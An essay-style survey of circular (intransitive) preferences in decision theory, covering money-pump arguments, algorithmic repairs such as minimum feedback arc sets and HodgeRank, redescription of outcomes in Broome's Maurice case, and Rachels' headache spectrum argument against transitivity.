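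Someone who stays in San Jose overrides their preference for San Francisco, and someone who never leaves San Francisco overrides their preference for Oakland. Armstrong acknowledges that the more choices such an agent faces, the more it comes to resemble an expected-utility maximiser. He proposes repairing cycles one at a time, when a decision makes it necessary. The professor could keep his cycle until the dean turned up. In the simpler pump, the rule would forbid him to pay $20 for his own contract. He would then have to either settle for B despite preferring A−, or keep A despite preferring C.

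Which preference the agent gives up may depend on an accident, such as where it is at the time. Armstrong replies that designing a utility function in advance is just as arbitrary, because something outside the preferences has to break the cycle either way. That is true, but someone who repairs a cycle in advance can at least ask which preference they are least sure of.

A commenter on Armstrong's post raised a problem for anyone who wants to satisfy the VNM axioms. Suppose an agent would settle on preferring X to Y if it faced that choice first. Suppose also that if it first faced a choice between a gamble with even chances of X or Z and a gamble with even chances of Y or Z, it would settle on preferring the gamble with Y. These dispositions violate independence, even if the agent's preferences would be consistent once settled.

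### Choosing from all three at once

Suppose the dean puts the three contracts on the desk and tells the professor to take one. Whichever he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson cites the economist Gordon Tullock's *The Irrationality of Intransitivity* (1964) for this argument, and suggests that Davidson and colleagues may have meant only this with their story of Mr. S. One reader of the LessWrong post on circular preferences asked which you would pick if offered X, Y or Z with no strings attached. Spotting the loop doesn't help, because the professor has no trade to refuse. Sticking to a plan doesn't help either, because every plan ends with one of the three contracts.

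Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, gave an example in which nobody wastes anything. Someone can fill the universe with one of three kinds of experience, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Dai asked how this person would decide, and another participant answered that they might want to rotate among the three. That may be so, but rotating is a fourth option, and wanting it does not settle which of the three to choose if rotating is unavailable. A similar reply appears in *A confusion about preference orderings*, which considers an agent happy to go from A to B to C forever, paying each time round. This agent likes a certain history of the world, and its preferences between histories may contain no cycle.

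This argument works without an exploiter, a payment or any assumption about future choices, but it assumes that a rational person never picks an option when they prefer another available one. Some choice rules for cyclic preferences allow such choices. The argument also needs an exception for cases with infinitely many options. Someone who can have any sum of money they name will always prefer a larger one, and nobody would call their preferences irrational for that. This exception doesn't cover the professor, who has only three contracts to choose from.

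In 2013 Gustafsson proposed a more direct version of the money-pump argument, without the series of trades. He argued that this version works if the usual one does, and that objections about foresight and planning do not affect it. In *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, Levy (2014) argues that parallel objections apply to it. He thinks that in both versions an agent can avoid the threat of exploitation without removing the accompanying irrationality. If so, exploitation is at most a symptom of what is wrong with a cycle, and avoiding exploitation does not show that the cycle is harmless.

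### What the argument presupposes

Kaj Sotala, who raised the case of the couple who undress every evening, thinks money-pump stories assume too much, because they make it seem as if money were all that mattered. Someone who runs a betting office should make sure that nobody can exploit the odds, but people care about many things, and ordinary life has no single resource that everyone is trying to save. Sotala concludes that the VNM axioms bind people only if they have a preference about their own preferences, such as wanting ones that do not waste resources.

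Gustafsson needs less than this. The professor only has to prefer A to A−, which is an ordinary preference between contracts and one he already has. He does not have to care only or even mainly about money. He ends up with A− when he could have kept A, so he is worse off by his own preferences.

Gustafsson objects only to paying for something one could have kept for free. Suppose someone with orderly preferences can keep accepting larger and larger sums of money but must pay it all back, with a little extra, if they never stop. Gustafsson argues that accepting every offer cannot be rational, because someone who expected to accept every later offer should refuse the first. But wherever they stop, they could have had more by stopping later. If missing a sure gain proved that someone's preferences were irrational, this person's orderly preferences would be irrational too.

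What counts as losing by one's own lights is also less clear than it seems. Johanna Thoma argues that money-pump arguments combine two standards. The first compares the professor's choice at each offer with the options still open to him, which is why he must take C at the third. The second compares his final result with the options he had at the start, when A was available for nothing. She thinks that no single instrumental standard supports both. (The assumption she criticises is stronger than Gustafsson's ban on paying, but his also depends on what was available at the start.) Gustafsson answers that people can accept both standards, since the two never conflict for anyone who satisfies expected-utility theory, and that being forced to break one of them is exactly what makes a cycle irrational. That will convince people who already think that both apply, but others can say that the professor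 did nothing wrong at any step and that there is nothing further to judge. Rabinowicz also questions whether exploitability must be proof of irrationality.

Sotala is therefore right that the professor's preferences between contracts are not enough to show that his cycle is defective. The professor would also lose something by giving up one of those preferences, and he might rather risk $20. Gustafsson would say that the risk doesn't matter, because preferences that could force such a payment are defective even if the dean never appears. That is a principle about rationality, and it does not follow from anything the professor wants. But it does not have to be a preference about preferences either. The professor can accept it because he finds it convincing, as he did the axioms.

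## Procedures for repairing a circular preference

If the money-pump argument works, the professor has a reason to break his cycle but no guidance on where to break it. He needs a procedure that takes his pairwise preferences and returns an ordering of the contracts. Several procedures do this, but they do not all give him the same ordering.

In a diagram of preferences, an arrow from X to Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, so a circular preference is a loop of arrows. A number on each arrow can show the strength of the preference. The professor has A → B with strength 3, B → C with strength 2 and C → A with strength 1.

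### Reversing as little as possible

One natural rule is to give up as little as possible by choosing the ordering that reverses preferences with the lowest total strength.

| Ordering, best first | Preferences reversed | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 3 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 3 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 4 |
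| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 5 |

The professor gives up his preference for C over A and ranks the contracts A, B, C. He needs the strengths of his preferences to reach this result. If he only counted reversals, reversing any one of the three preferences would do equally well.

Computer scientists call a set of arrows a feedback arc set if removing it leaves no loops. Finding the one with the smallest total is the minimum feedback arc set problem. Song, Yang and Zang (2026) describe it in *Tournament Ranking* as ranking the players in a tournament with as few upsets as possible, where an upset is a lower-ranked player beating a higher-ranked one.

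Three options have only 6 orderings, but ten have more than 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. Some methods are better than checking every ordering, but the problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found an algorithm for it whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of options, and finding one would also give such algorithms for a huge class of other problems. Song and colleagues note that the problem remains NP-hard even with exactly one arrow between every two options, as for an agent who is never indifferent or undecided. In that case, fast algorithms can still get as close to the minimum as one likes. Song and colleagues also give an exact algorithm for preferences that avoid four particular patterns of arrows. The difficulty would matter to someone ordering hundreds of options, but three contracts are few enough to check every ordering.

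*The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) combines rankings by cancelling loops. It subtracts the largest circulation, a flow along the arrows where as much enters each option as leaves it. In the professor's case, this circulation sends one unit round the loop, because C → A has a strength of only 1. Subtracting it leaves A → B with strength 2, B → C with strength 1 and nothing between C and A, so the ordering is again A, B, C.

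### Fitting scores to the strengths

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) present HodgeRank, a method that finds scores whose differences match the strengths of the pairwise preferences as closely as possible. They designed it for large, incomplete data such as film ratings, but the "voters" whose comparisons it combines can also be different criteria for judging the options. May used such criteria to explain cycles in one person's preferences.

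No scores can match the professor's strengths exactly, because differences in score always add up to zero round a loop and his strengths add up to 6. HodgeRank therefore picks the scores that minimise the sum of the squared errors:

(s_A − s_B − 3)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)².

The three errors must add up to 6, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, so each is 2. Subtracting 2 from every arrow leaves 1, 0 and −1. A is then ahead of B by 1, B is level with C, and C is behind A by 1. If the scores average zero, A scores 2/3 and B and C score −1/3 each.

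A comes first again, but B and C now tie. With a single loop of three options, a preference keeps its direction only if it is stronger than the average round the loop, and the preference for B over C is exactly average. (A theory that gives up transitivity can use the same strengths to recommend a lottery in which C has the highest chance.)

If the professor preferred A to B by 4 instead of 3, the least-squares method would rank the contracts A, C, B. It would place C above B even though his preference between those two had not changed, because a stronger preference for A over B lowers B's overall score. That makes sense if the strengths are rough measurements of a single underlying value, but less sense if they describe three separate comparisons, as the professor's do.

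The method also measures how much of the original preferences the scores leave out. The squares of the professor's strengths add up to 14, and the squares of the fitted differences add up to 2. The remaining 12, six-sevenths of the total, comes from the loop. Jiang and colleagues use the size of this remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They think a large remainder may mean that no reasonable overall ranking exists, and they point out that cycles are not always errors. By that standard, the professor should not put much trust in A's lead.

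With more options, the location of the loops also matters. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, gourmets may have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group of foods to the first. A ranking can then be reliable between the groups even though it is unreliable within them. The scores also take little computation, since the work grows at most as the cube of the number of options.

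### Seven criteria for a repair

In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the pseudonymous writer niplav systematically compares the two approaches. niplav draws preferences as arrows between options, where a missing arrow means a preferential gap and a pair of opposite arrows means indifference. Five options allow 33,554,432 such diagrams, of which only 120 represent a consistent strict ordering.

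One of niplav's methods finds the orderings that require adding or removing the fewest arrows. niplav proves that removing a minimum feedback arc set and then filling in the missing arrows gives the same results. The other method gives every arrow a strength of 1 and ranks the options by their HodgeRank scores. If the strengths of the professor's preferences were left out, he would get three equally good orderings from the first method and a three-way tie from the second.

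| Criterion | Fewest edits | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Every consistent ordering is the result for some input | Yes | Yes |
| Consistent preferences come out unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| The running time is polynomial | No (NP-hard) | Yes |
| There is only one result | No | Only if ties count |
| The number of results is polynomial | No | Only if ties count |
| Every largest consistent part survives in some result | No | No |
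| If all of one group beat all of another, they still do | Yes | Unproved |

"Polynomial" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the number of options. The edit method can fail this test because, if an agent has no preferences, every ordering is equally close to its empty drawing, so ten options give more than 3.6 million results. Under the last criterion, the gourmets should still prefer truffles to hot dogs after the repair. niplav could not prove that least squares always satisfies this criterion, but found no exceptions after checking every drawing with up to five options and random samples with up to thirteen.

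A "largest consistent part" is a set of options that the agent ranks consistently, but would no longer rank consistently if any other option were added. Someone may rank all fruit consistently, and all dairy products too, while having cycles across food in general. It seems reasonable to ask that a repair leave the ranking of fruit alone, but niplav proves that no method can preserve every such part in at least one of its results and also keep the number of results polynomial.

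The proof uses several three-option cycles, ranked so that the agent prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. A largest consistent part contains exactly one arrow from each cycle, so ten cycles give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such parts. An ordering can keep only two of the three arrows in each cycle, so it contains at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of the parts. Covering them all therefore takes at least 58 orderings, and this minimum grows by half with each further cycle, so no algorithm could write out the list in polynomial time.

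The professor has the same problem on a small scale. Each of his three preferences is consistent by itself, but any ordering loses at least one of them. He would need two orderings to preserve all three, which is little help when he has to sign one contract. In practice, how often a method preserves consistent parts may matter more than whether it always does. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reports trials in which least squares preserved all the consistent parts in 96.5 percent of the drawings with four options, but in only 32.6 percent of a random sample with ten. The edit method did better on average.

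These criteria can be used to compare repairs, but they give no reason to make one. In a summary of the work, niplav (2023) explains that the VNM axioms were chosen "purely out of convenience", in the hope that the lessons would carry over to whatever the right theory of preference turns out to be.

### From an ordering to a utility function

Even a perfect ordering of the contracts would leave the repair unfinished, because it would not ensure independence or continuity. As niplav points out, those two axioms are about lotteries, so preferences between sure outcomes can violate only completeness and transitivity.

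Suppose the professor settles on the order A, B, C, and let A have utility 1 and C utility 0. The ordering shows only that B's utility lies somewhere between them. As with Bangkok in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, its exact value depends on what chance of getting A, and otherwise C, he would find just as good as B. The same ordering allows that chance to be 80 percent, in which case he prefers B to a coin toss between A and C, or 30 percent, in which case he prefers the coin toss.

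He cannot get the answer from his original strengths, since they are not differences in utility. The least-squares scores are consistent with one another, though, and niplav suggests they can act as a utility function. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would give A a utility of 1 and both B and C a utility of 0. This would be right only if the strengths reflected the risks he was willing to take. He may instead have based them on how much he would regret each choice, or how long he would hesitate over it.

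Reversing a preference between sure outcomes can also require reversing preferences between lotteries. If the professor now prefers A to C, independence requires him to prefer a one-in-ten chance of A to a one-in-ten chance of C, as long as the lotteries are otherwise identical. The same holds for every other nonzero probability. If he previously preferred the lotteries with C, he has to reverse infinitely many preferences, so the number of reversals no longer measures how much he is giving up.

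niplav tried two ways of representing inconsistent preferences between lotteries and found neither satisfactory. Arrows with strengths cannot represent someone who prefers a 75 percent chance of A, with B otherwise, to a 25 percent chance, but also prefers a 30 percent chance to a 70 percent chance. The first preference requires an arrow from A to B, and the second requires one from B to A. A complete list of preferences between lotteries could include both, but it would be uncountably long, and niplav found no way to repair one.

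### Strength, confidence and reasons

The case for using strengths is that, by his own account, the professor gives up less by reversing a weak preference than a strong one. But he may be quite sure of a weak preference and doubtful about a strong one.

HodgeRank can take account of both strength and confidence. Jiang and colleagues give each comparison a weight as well as a strength, and the method finds the scores that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors. In their data the weight is the number of people who made the comparison, but it could represent confidence instead. Suppose the professor gives his preference for C over A a weight of 4 and the other two preferences a weight of 1 each. The best-fitting scores now put C ahead of A by 1/3 and A ahead of B by 1/3. C, the assistant professorship, comes first, although the preference for C over A is still the weakest of the three.

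Using confidence as a guide is easiest to justify when the professor has a true ranking that his comparisons can get right or wrong. Suppose he does, every ranking is equally likely beforehand, and each comparison is an independent, fallible judgment about the true ranking. If he is 60 percent sure that A beats B, 70 percent sure that B beats C, and 95 percent sure that C beats A, the most likely ranking is B, C, A. Finding it is again a feedback arc set problem, with each arrow weighted by the logarithm of the odds that the comparison is correct.

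This approach treats a cycle as a measurement error. It suits Arnold Rose's students, because most of their circular patterns had disappeared two months later. But the professor holds his three preferences steadily, and it is less clear what he could be mistaken about.

He could also examine his reasons. He thinks each step up in rank is worth more than $500. If the steps add up, two of them are worth more than $1,000, and he should give up C over A. But he may realise that he ignored the $500 each time because it seemed too small to matter, even though two such differences add up to $1,000, which does matter to him. In that case he should reconsider the two stronger preferences. The employer who ignored small gaps in IQ could reason similarly. Because the tests are unreliable, he has reason to give a small gap little weight, but not to ignore it. If he ranked the candidates by one overall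 score for intelligence and experience, his preferences could not form a cycle. A procedure that uses only the numbers on the arrows cannot take such reasons into account.

A reader of niplav's earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, similarly wrote that human preferences should be repaired by drawing on what people want their preferences to be, and "not solely in the simplest way". Another suggestion in the discussion was to penalise some edits more than others, for example by giving the removal of an arrow 1.5 times the penalty for adding one. Such penalties would change the result, but someone has to set them, and whether they can be derived from the agent's own preferences is a further problem.

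### The order of the questions

A person can also repair a cycle without meaning to, by answering questions one at a time and treating earlier answers as binding. If the professor says he prefers A to B and then B to C, transitivity commits him to A over C, so nobody needs to ask him about that pair, and his ordering is A, B, C. If he is asked about B and C first and then C and A, his ordering is B, C, A, and if he is asked about C and A first and then A and B, it is C, A, B. The order of the questions therefore determines which contract he ranks first, even though he answers each question sincerely.

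MacIver's *Order dependence in preference elicitation* gives an example in which the order of the offers affects what you choose, even without a cycle. Someone offers you either $100, or $200 if a certain set of 1,000 logical formulas can all be true together. Working that out could take an enormous amount of computation, so you take the $100. Now suppose the first offer had been either $100, or $200 if one particular assignment of values makes all the formulas true. That is easy enough to calculate, so you check the assignment, find that it works, and take the $200. When the original offer comes next, you already know that the formulas can all be true together, so you take the $200 again.

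If you had to stand by your answers, starting with the harder question would cost you money. The harder bet pays whenever the easier one does, so if you prefer $100 to the harder bet, you must also prefer $100 to the easier one. You would then have to turn down a bet that you could have checked and won. MacIver concludes that demanding consistency in advance can turn a reasonable amount of computation into an unreasonable amount.

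In this example, asking the easier question first is better because it leads you to discover something useful. The professor learns nothing from his questions, so he has no such reason to prefer one order. He could start with his strongest preferences, but that again raises the question of whether strength is the right guide.

The timing of repairs can also matter. niplav considers an agent that revises its list of options twice, where a revision might be replacing "land animals" with mammals and insects. In one example, the agent slightly prefers one final option to another if it applies HodgeRank after each revision, but is indifferent between them if it applies HodgeRank only at the end.

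### Whether reflection has one end point

Perhaps the professor should think harder instead of following a procedure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a traveller, Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays each time to swap her ticket for one she prefers. If she thought more about how much she could lose, she would settle on ranking New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third.

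Carlsmith uses Francene to illustrate the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. On this view, her present preference for Los Angeles over New York can be a mistake even though nothing outside her makes it one. However, the example simply stipulates which ordering she would arrive at. She would be equally safe from losses with San Francisco first and New York last, or with Los Angeles first and San Francisco last, so something else about her must explain why she would arrive at the stipulated ordering.

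More information might provide it. She could visit all three cities and find that she had been wrong about Los Angeles. But Carlsmith doubts that information alone always leads to one answer. The order in which people read books, meet friends and have experiences can affect what they end up valuing, even if they would eventually go through all of them either way. Asking Francene afterwards whether she reflected in the right way doesn't help much either, because she could believe the process had improved her judgment whichever city she came to favour.

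One reply is to hope that all reasonable ways of reflecting reach the same conclusion. Another is to accept that they may not, and to rely on whatever they agree about. But Francene could reach three different orderings by reversing one preference, and there is no pair of cities that all three rank the same way. Carlsmith thinks that at such points a person has to create an answer and cannot simply discover one. If he is right, Francene may choose New York without having been mistaken about Los Angeles before.

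## Describing the options differently so that the cycle disappears

Every repair requires the agent to give up at least one preference. Redescription is meant to avoid this. The agent keeps the axioms and makes the same choices as before, but describes the options in more detail, so that what looked like one option turns out to be two.

### Maurice stays at home

Maurice, a traveller in Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?*, prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives his reasons. Mountains frighten Maurice, so he would rather see Rome. Cities bore him, so he would rather stay at home than see Rome. But he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and he does not want to be a coward. (Choosing Rome over the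 mountains doesn't bother him, because he regards that as cultured.)

If those are his reasons, "home" covers two different outcomes:

- H₁: staying at home when the alternative was Rome
- H₂: staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering, which is cowardly

Maurice's preferences are then H₁ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H₂. This ordering has no cycle, and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent it. He still makes the same choice from each pair. Broome calls this move reindividuation, because individuating outcomes means deciding which of them count as the same.

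The finer list also shows what to choose when all three options are available, a question the professor could not answer. Staying at home would be cowardly when mountaineering is on offer, so it is H₂ and ranks last, and Maurice should go to Rome.

With the options redescribed, completeness and transitivity also require Maurice to prefer H₁ to mountaineering, Rome to H₂, and H₁ to H₂. Nobody can offer him any of these pairs as a choice between two holidays. If he is offered home or mountaineering, for example, staying home is H₂ rather than H₁.

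### If every difference counts

Filipović gives a less sympathetic example, Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. Like Maurice, Herb can split the Fiat option in two. He then ranks "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" first and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" last.

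This works for any pattern of choices between pairs. Take the professor's contracts, and let A_B stand for "A, having turned down B". His three preferences become

A_B ≻ B_A, B_C ≻ C_B, C_A ≻ A_C.

There are now six options, and each appears in only one comparison, so the preferences cannot form a chain or a loop. Assigning 1 to the option on the left of each comparison and 0 to the one on the right produces a utility function. The same argument works whatever the contracts are. If any difference may split one outcome into two, everyone's pairwise choices satisfy transitivity, and the axiom rules out no possible behavior.

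Decision theorists had this worry before Broome, as Baccelli and Mongin (2021) recount in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* They quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1975 that unconstrained redescription leaves the theory "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Tversky was discussing gambles, where people may violate the independence axiom. Someone who violates it by favouring a certain $1 million can say that winning nothing feels worse after giving up a sure thing. Winning nothing after giving up a sure thing then counts as a different outcome from winning nothing when there was no sure thing to give up, and the person's choices no longer conflict.

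Baccelli and Mongin add two objections to redescriptions of this kind, and both apply to Maurice. First, people redescribe options selectively. If refusing the mountains makes staying at home cowardly, then going to the mountains when he could have stayed at home may be brave, and that should appear in the list too. Second, the axiom survives only because it has stopped applying. Maurice's first two preferences used to conflict with his third. After the split they have no bearing on it, so transitivity permits him to prefer mountaineering to H₂ but gives him no reason to.

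### Broome's limit

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also states this as a requirement of indifference, under which people may list outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in that way.

The two versions lead to the same result. Suppose cowardice were no reason to prefer H₁ to H₂. The first version would treat H₁ and H₂ as one option, which would bring back the original cycle. The second would keep them apart but require Maurice to be indifferent between them. His preferences would then have to be H₁ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H₂ ∼ H₁, which still violates transitivity.

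Whether Maurice is rational therefore depends on whether cowardice is worth avoiding, and the VNM axioms contain nothing about that. Broome's answer relies on a theory of goodness. If staying at home would be cowardly, this makes the outcome worse, and Maurice has good reason to count it as a separate outcome.

Other cases are harder to judge. In one of Filipović's variations, Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split the outcome, Herb's hatred seems to be one too, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. If it isn't, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something he minds.

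Broome directs this argument at moderate Humeans. They cannot require Maurice to be indifferent between H₁ and H₂, because that would forbid a single preference. Without such a requirement, their ban on cycles excludes nothing. Mamou, who defends moderate Humeans in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, would leave the problem to a separate theory of how to represent decisions. Before anyone assesses Maurice's preferences, he has to say which list includes everything he cares about. He is irrational if it is the list of three holidays, but not if it is the list of four outcomes. He cannot claim that both are complete. Mamou wants to settle the list first because people could otherwise blame every bad decision on a bad description.

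This stops Maurice from switching lists when it suits him, but as Filipović points out, it doesn't stop Herb, because he can insist from the start that he cares which shares he is turning down.

Mamou also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem. Jeffrey assigns a value to propositions, such as "Maurice stays at home", and his theory gives the same advice however finely one divides them. The value of staying at home is an average of its two forms, weighted by how likely each is:

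V(home) = P(not cowardly | home) × V(H₁) + P(cowardly | home) × V(H₂).

If H₁ is worth 3, H₂ is worth 0 and the chances are equal, home is worth 1.5. That puts it between Rome at 2 and mountaineering at 1, so there is no cycle. But once someone offers Maurice the mountains, he knows that staying at home would be cowardly, and the value of staying drops to 0. He can still say he was never comparing plain "home" with anything. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory does not settle whether Maurice is right to describe the choice that way.

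### Dreier's question

In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier defends the Humean view. His test relies on what agents do care about, not what they should care about. He argues that an unusual preference might make sense of someone's choices even if the person doesn't have it. So the test is to ask Maurice whether it matters to him that staying at home would mean turning down the mountains. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were intransitive, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational.

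If it does matter to him, he has to compare H₁ with mountaineering. Dreier calls a preference between these two non-practical because Maurice can never act on it. But Maurice can imagine staying at home without being a coward and ask himself whether he would like that better than climbing. Transitivity requires him to say yes. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are H₁ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H₁, and the finer description has not removed the cycle. The axiom therefore rules out some preferences again, though it still doesn't rule out any pattern of choices.

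Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would not prefer H₁ to the mountains, so she fails the test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as his. The obvious answer is to split Rome instead of home, and compare "Rome when the alternative was mountaineering" with home. Mamou thinks this asks too much of people, who would have to check every comparison of this kind before they could claim to be rational. Three options divide into six finer ones, which form 15 pairs, but ten options divide into 90, which form 4,005 pairs. Checking them all is a serious burden for someone who doesn't know which comparisons matter, but Mauricette does know, because she can say what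 bothers her about Rome.

Filipović objects that Herb passes the test, since he may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, yet his choices still look just as circular. A Humean can reply that Herb's only aim was supposed to be a high return, and a Fiat share pays the same whatever he turned down to get it. If he still treats Fiat as a different option depending on the alternative, he is either choosing bad means to his end or has another end that he left out. A Humean can criticise him in the first case, but in the second has to accept that he is merely odd.

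### Piper on cycles and emptiness

The philosopher Adrian Piper thinks that cycles reveal a deeper fault in utility theory. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* (2008) examines the principle that people maximise utility in everything they do. If an action counts as maximising a woman's utility just because she performed it, the principle fits whatever she does, consistent or not. Piper points out that we can also interpret any ranking she has at a given moment as the result of consistent comparisons between the options available then.

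The usual response is to add axioms that forbid cycles. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper replies that this keeps the theory consistent only by giving up its universal application. The person with cyclical preferences still exists and has only been labelled irrational. Without the axioms, the theory applies to her too, but it rules nothing out. Piper likens the link between cycles and emptiness to the link between contradictions and tautologies.

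Her solution is to make the ban on cycles a matter of logic. According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of the first volume, no familiar axiom can exclude cycles unless it is subordinate to strictly logical constraints on preference. It adds that the standard notation of decision theory cannot express these constraints. *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014) applies transitivity to the professor's preferences two at a time, so that he ranks every pair of contracts both ways.

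Every step of that derivation uses transitivity, so it gives no new reason to accept the axiom. Even if logic did forbid cyclic preferences, that would not settle how many outcomes Maurice faces. His preferences conflict only if H₁ and H₂ are the same outcome, just as "it is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other only if they concern the same place and time. People can escape a contradiction by drawing a distinction, but only if they meant that distinction when they spoke, so nobody concludes that logic is empty. This comparison favours Dreier's approach, which looks for the distinctions that agents actually make.

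### Selling Maurice his own shirt

The money pump might seem to be a test of which cycles are real, since a real cycle costs the agent money. Suppose Maurice is at home with no plans, and a travel agent makes him the dean's three offers from the simpler pump. He can first pay $20 to hear no more offers. If he declines, he can swap home for Rome, and if he declines that too, he can swap home for mountaineering. He would accept the third offer, because refusing would be cowardly. He would therefore take Rome at the second. So he pays the $20 at the first, because he prefers staying home, even after paying $20, to going to Rome.

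He has behaved exactly like the professor, but he has not paid for something that he could have kept for free. Refusing all three offers would have meant refusing the mountains, which would have left him with H₂. (He may decide that paying to avoid the offer is cowardly as well, in which case he will keep his money and go to Rome.)

Broome gives a similar reply to the standard pump, in which Maurice pays for every swap and goes all the way round the cycle. Broome writes that it is "as though you stole his shirt and then sold it back to ...", and that being rational is no protection against that. Filipović answers that the exploiter has no unfair advantage, such as knowing something that Maurice doesn't. If transitivity leaves people open to such trades, then avoiding exploitation is not much of a reason to be transitive. Even if Broome is right about Maurice, we cannot use the pump to tell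 whose preferences are cyclic until we have decided what counts as the same outcome. The professor would also escape Gustafsson's argument if being offered C really spoiled A for him.

### Going round the Bay

The online discussion in which Wei Dai raised the three kinds of experience began with a simpler case. One participant asked why he couldn't just want to travel from San Jose to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to San Jose. The only objection he could see was that the trip is wasteful, and it is wasteful only for someone who wants to reach a particular city. He suggested that a person might care about the route itself, or about an action for its own sake, as a musician might.

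His critic agreed that a utility function can value moving between cities, and different things at different times. But an agent with a real cycle would keep spending time and money on tickets it never used. The critic thought that people confuse wanting A, then B, then C with always being ready to trade A for B, B for C and C for A. The defender of the trip asked how to tell a money-pump argument from an assumption that preferences ignore time, but the critic did not understand the question.

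A comment on *A confusion about preference orderings* gives an example that separates changing tastes from circular preferences. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays will pay a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday, and gets what they want each time. But if they hold a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, trade it for a yellow-shirt ticket, trade that for a green-shirt ticket, and then pay a dollar to get the red one back, they end up with their original ticket and a dollar less. A change of taste between weekend and weekday can't explain these trades, because all three tickets are for the same Monday.

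The post's author objected that if people have preferences between whole histories of the world, almost any behaviour can be rational and the theory rules out very little. The commenter replied that the argument needs only one restriction, that the trades themselves do not affect what the agent prefers.

One can test whether the restriction holds for a particular traveller. Suppose she has a ticket to be in San Jose next Saturday. One can offer her a tour of all three cities for $60, or three ticket swaps at $20 each that end with her original ticket. The swaps can be offered one at a time without warning or as a single package.

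| Offer | She enjoys the trip | She enjoys trading | She has a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tour | Buys it | Has no reason to buy | Has no reason to buy |
| Swaps, one at a time | Refuses at least one | Accepts all three | Accepts all three |
| The same swaps as a package | Refuses | Buys it | Refuses |

A cycle shows up as a mismatch between the last two rows. She pays for every step but would not pay for the whole loop, because she prefers keeping her ticket to having the same ticket and $60 less. If she values the loop itself, whether as a journey or as a series of trades, she will pay for it knowing where it ends. She should also accept the finer description before she learns which choices it would justify.

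A similar test works for options that depend on what else is available. Maurice could stay at home with a clear conscience if mountaineering were off the list, so he would pay a little to have it removed before he chose, unless that also struck him as cowardly. If Herb means what he says about Fiat, he should be willing to pay to have Volkswagen taken off his list, even though this cannot raise the return on any share. If he wouldn't pay, he is using the finer description only as an excuse.

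The professor could redescribe his contracts in several ways, and which job he should take depends on the redescription. If the full professorship (A) lost its appeal whenever the $6,000 job (C) was available, he should take B when all three contracts are available. If B lost its appeal next to A, he should take C, and if C lost its appeal next to B, he should take A. Each redescription removes the cycle and preserves his three original preferences, so he cannot choose among them on those grounds. He would have to know which is true of him, and none is, because the contracts as described already include everything he cares about.

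## Giving up transitivity: the arguments and the theories that remain

If the professor will not change a preference, and no finer description of the contracts both fits his preferences and removes the cycle, he can still keep the cycle and reject transitivity. He would have a good reason to do so if some circular preferences were correct, because repairing them would replace a sound judgment with an unsound one. He would also need a new way to choose, since he could no longer use expected utility.

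### Nine headaches

Philosophers who think a cycle can be correct mostly rely on spectrum arguments, which connect two very different options by a series of small steps. In *Hedonic Value*, Stuart Rachels (1998) imagines nine headaches, labelled J to R. J is five minutes of excruciating migraine. Each headache after that lasts about twice as long as the one before and is somewhat milder. R is a whole day of pain that is only slightly worse than being unconscious.

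The argument has three steps:

1. Each headache is worse than the one before it, because it lasts at least twice as long and hurts only somewhat less.
2. If "worse than" is transitive, R is therefore worse than J.
3. But R is not worse than J. Most of the migraine sufferers Rachels talked to would rather have R.

Someone whose preferences follow these judgments prefers J to K, K to L and so on down to R, but prefers R to J. To rule out two irrelevant reasons for wanting the short headache, Rachels stipulates that the sufferer spends the rest of the day unconscious, so a short headache leaves no extra time for other things, and that nobody dreads the pain still to come.

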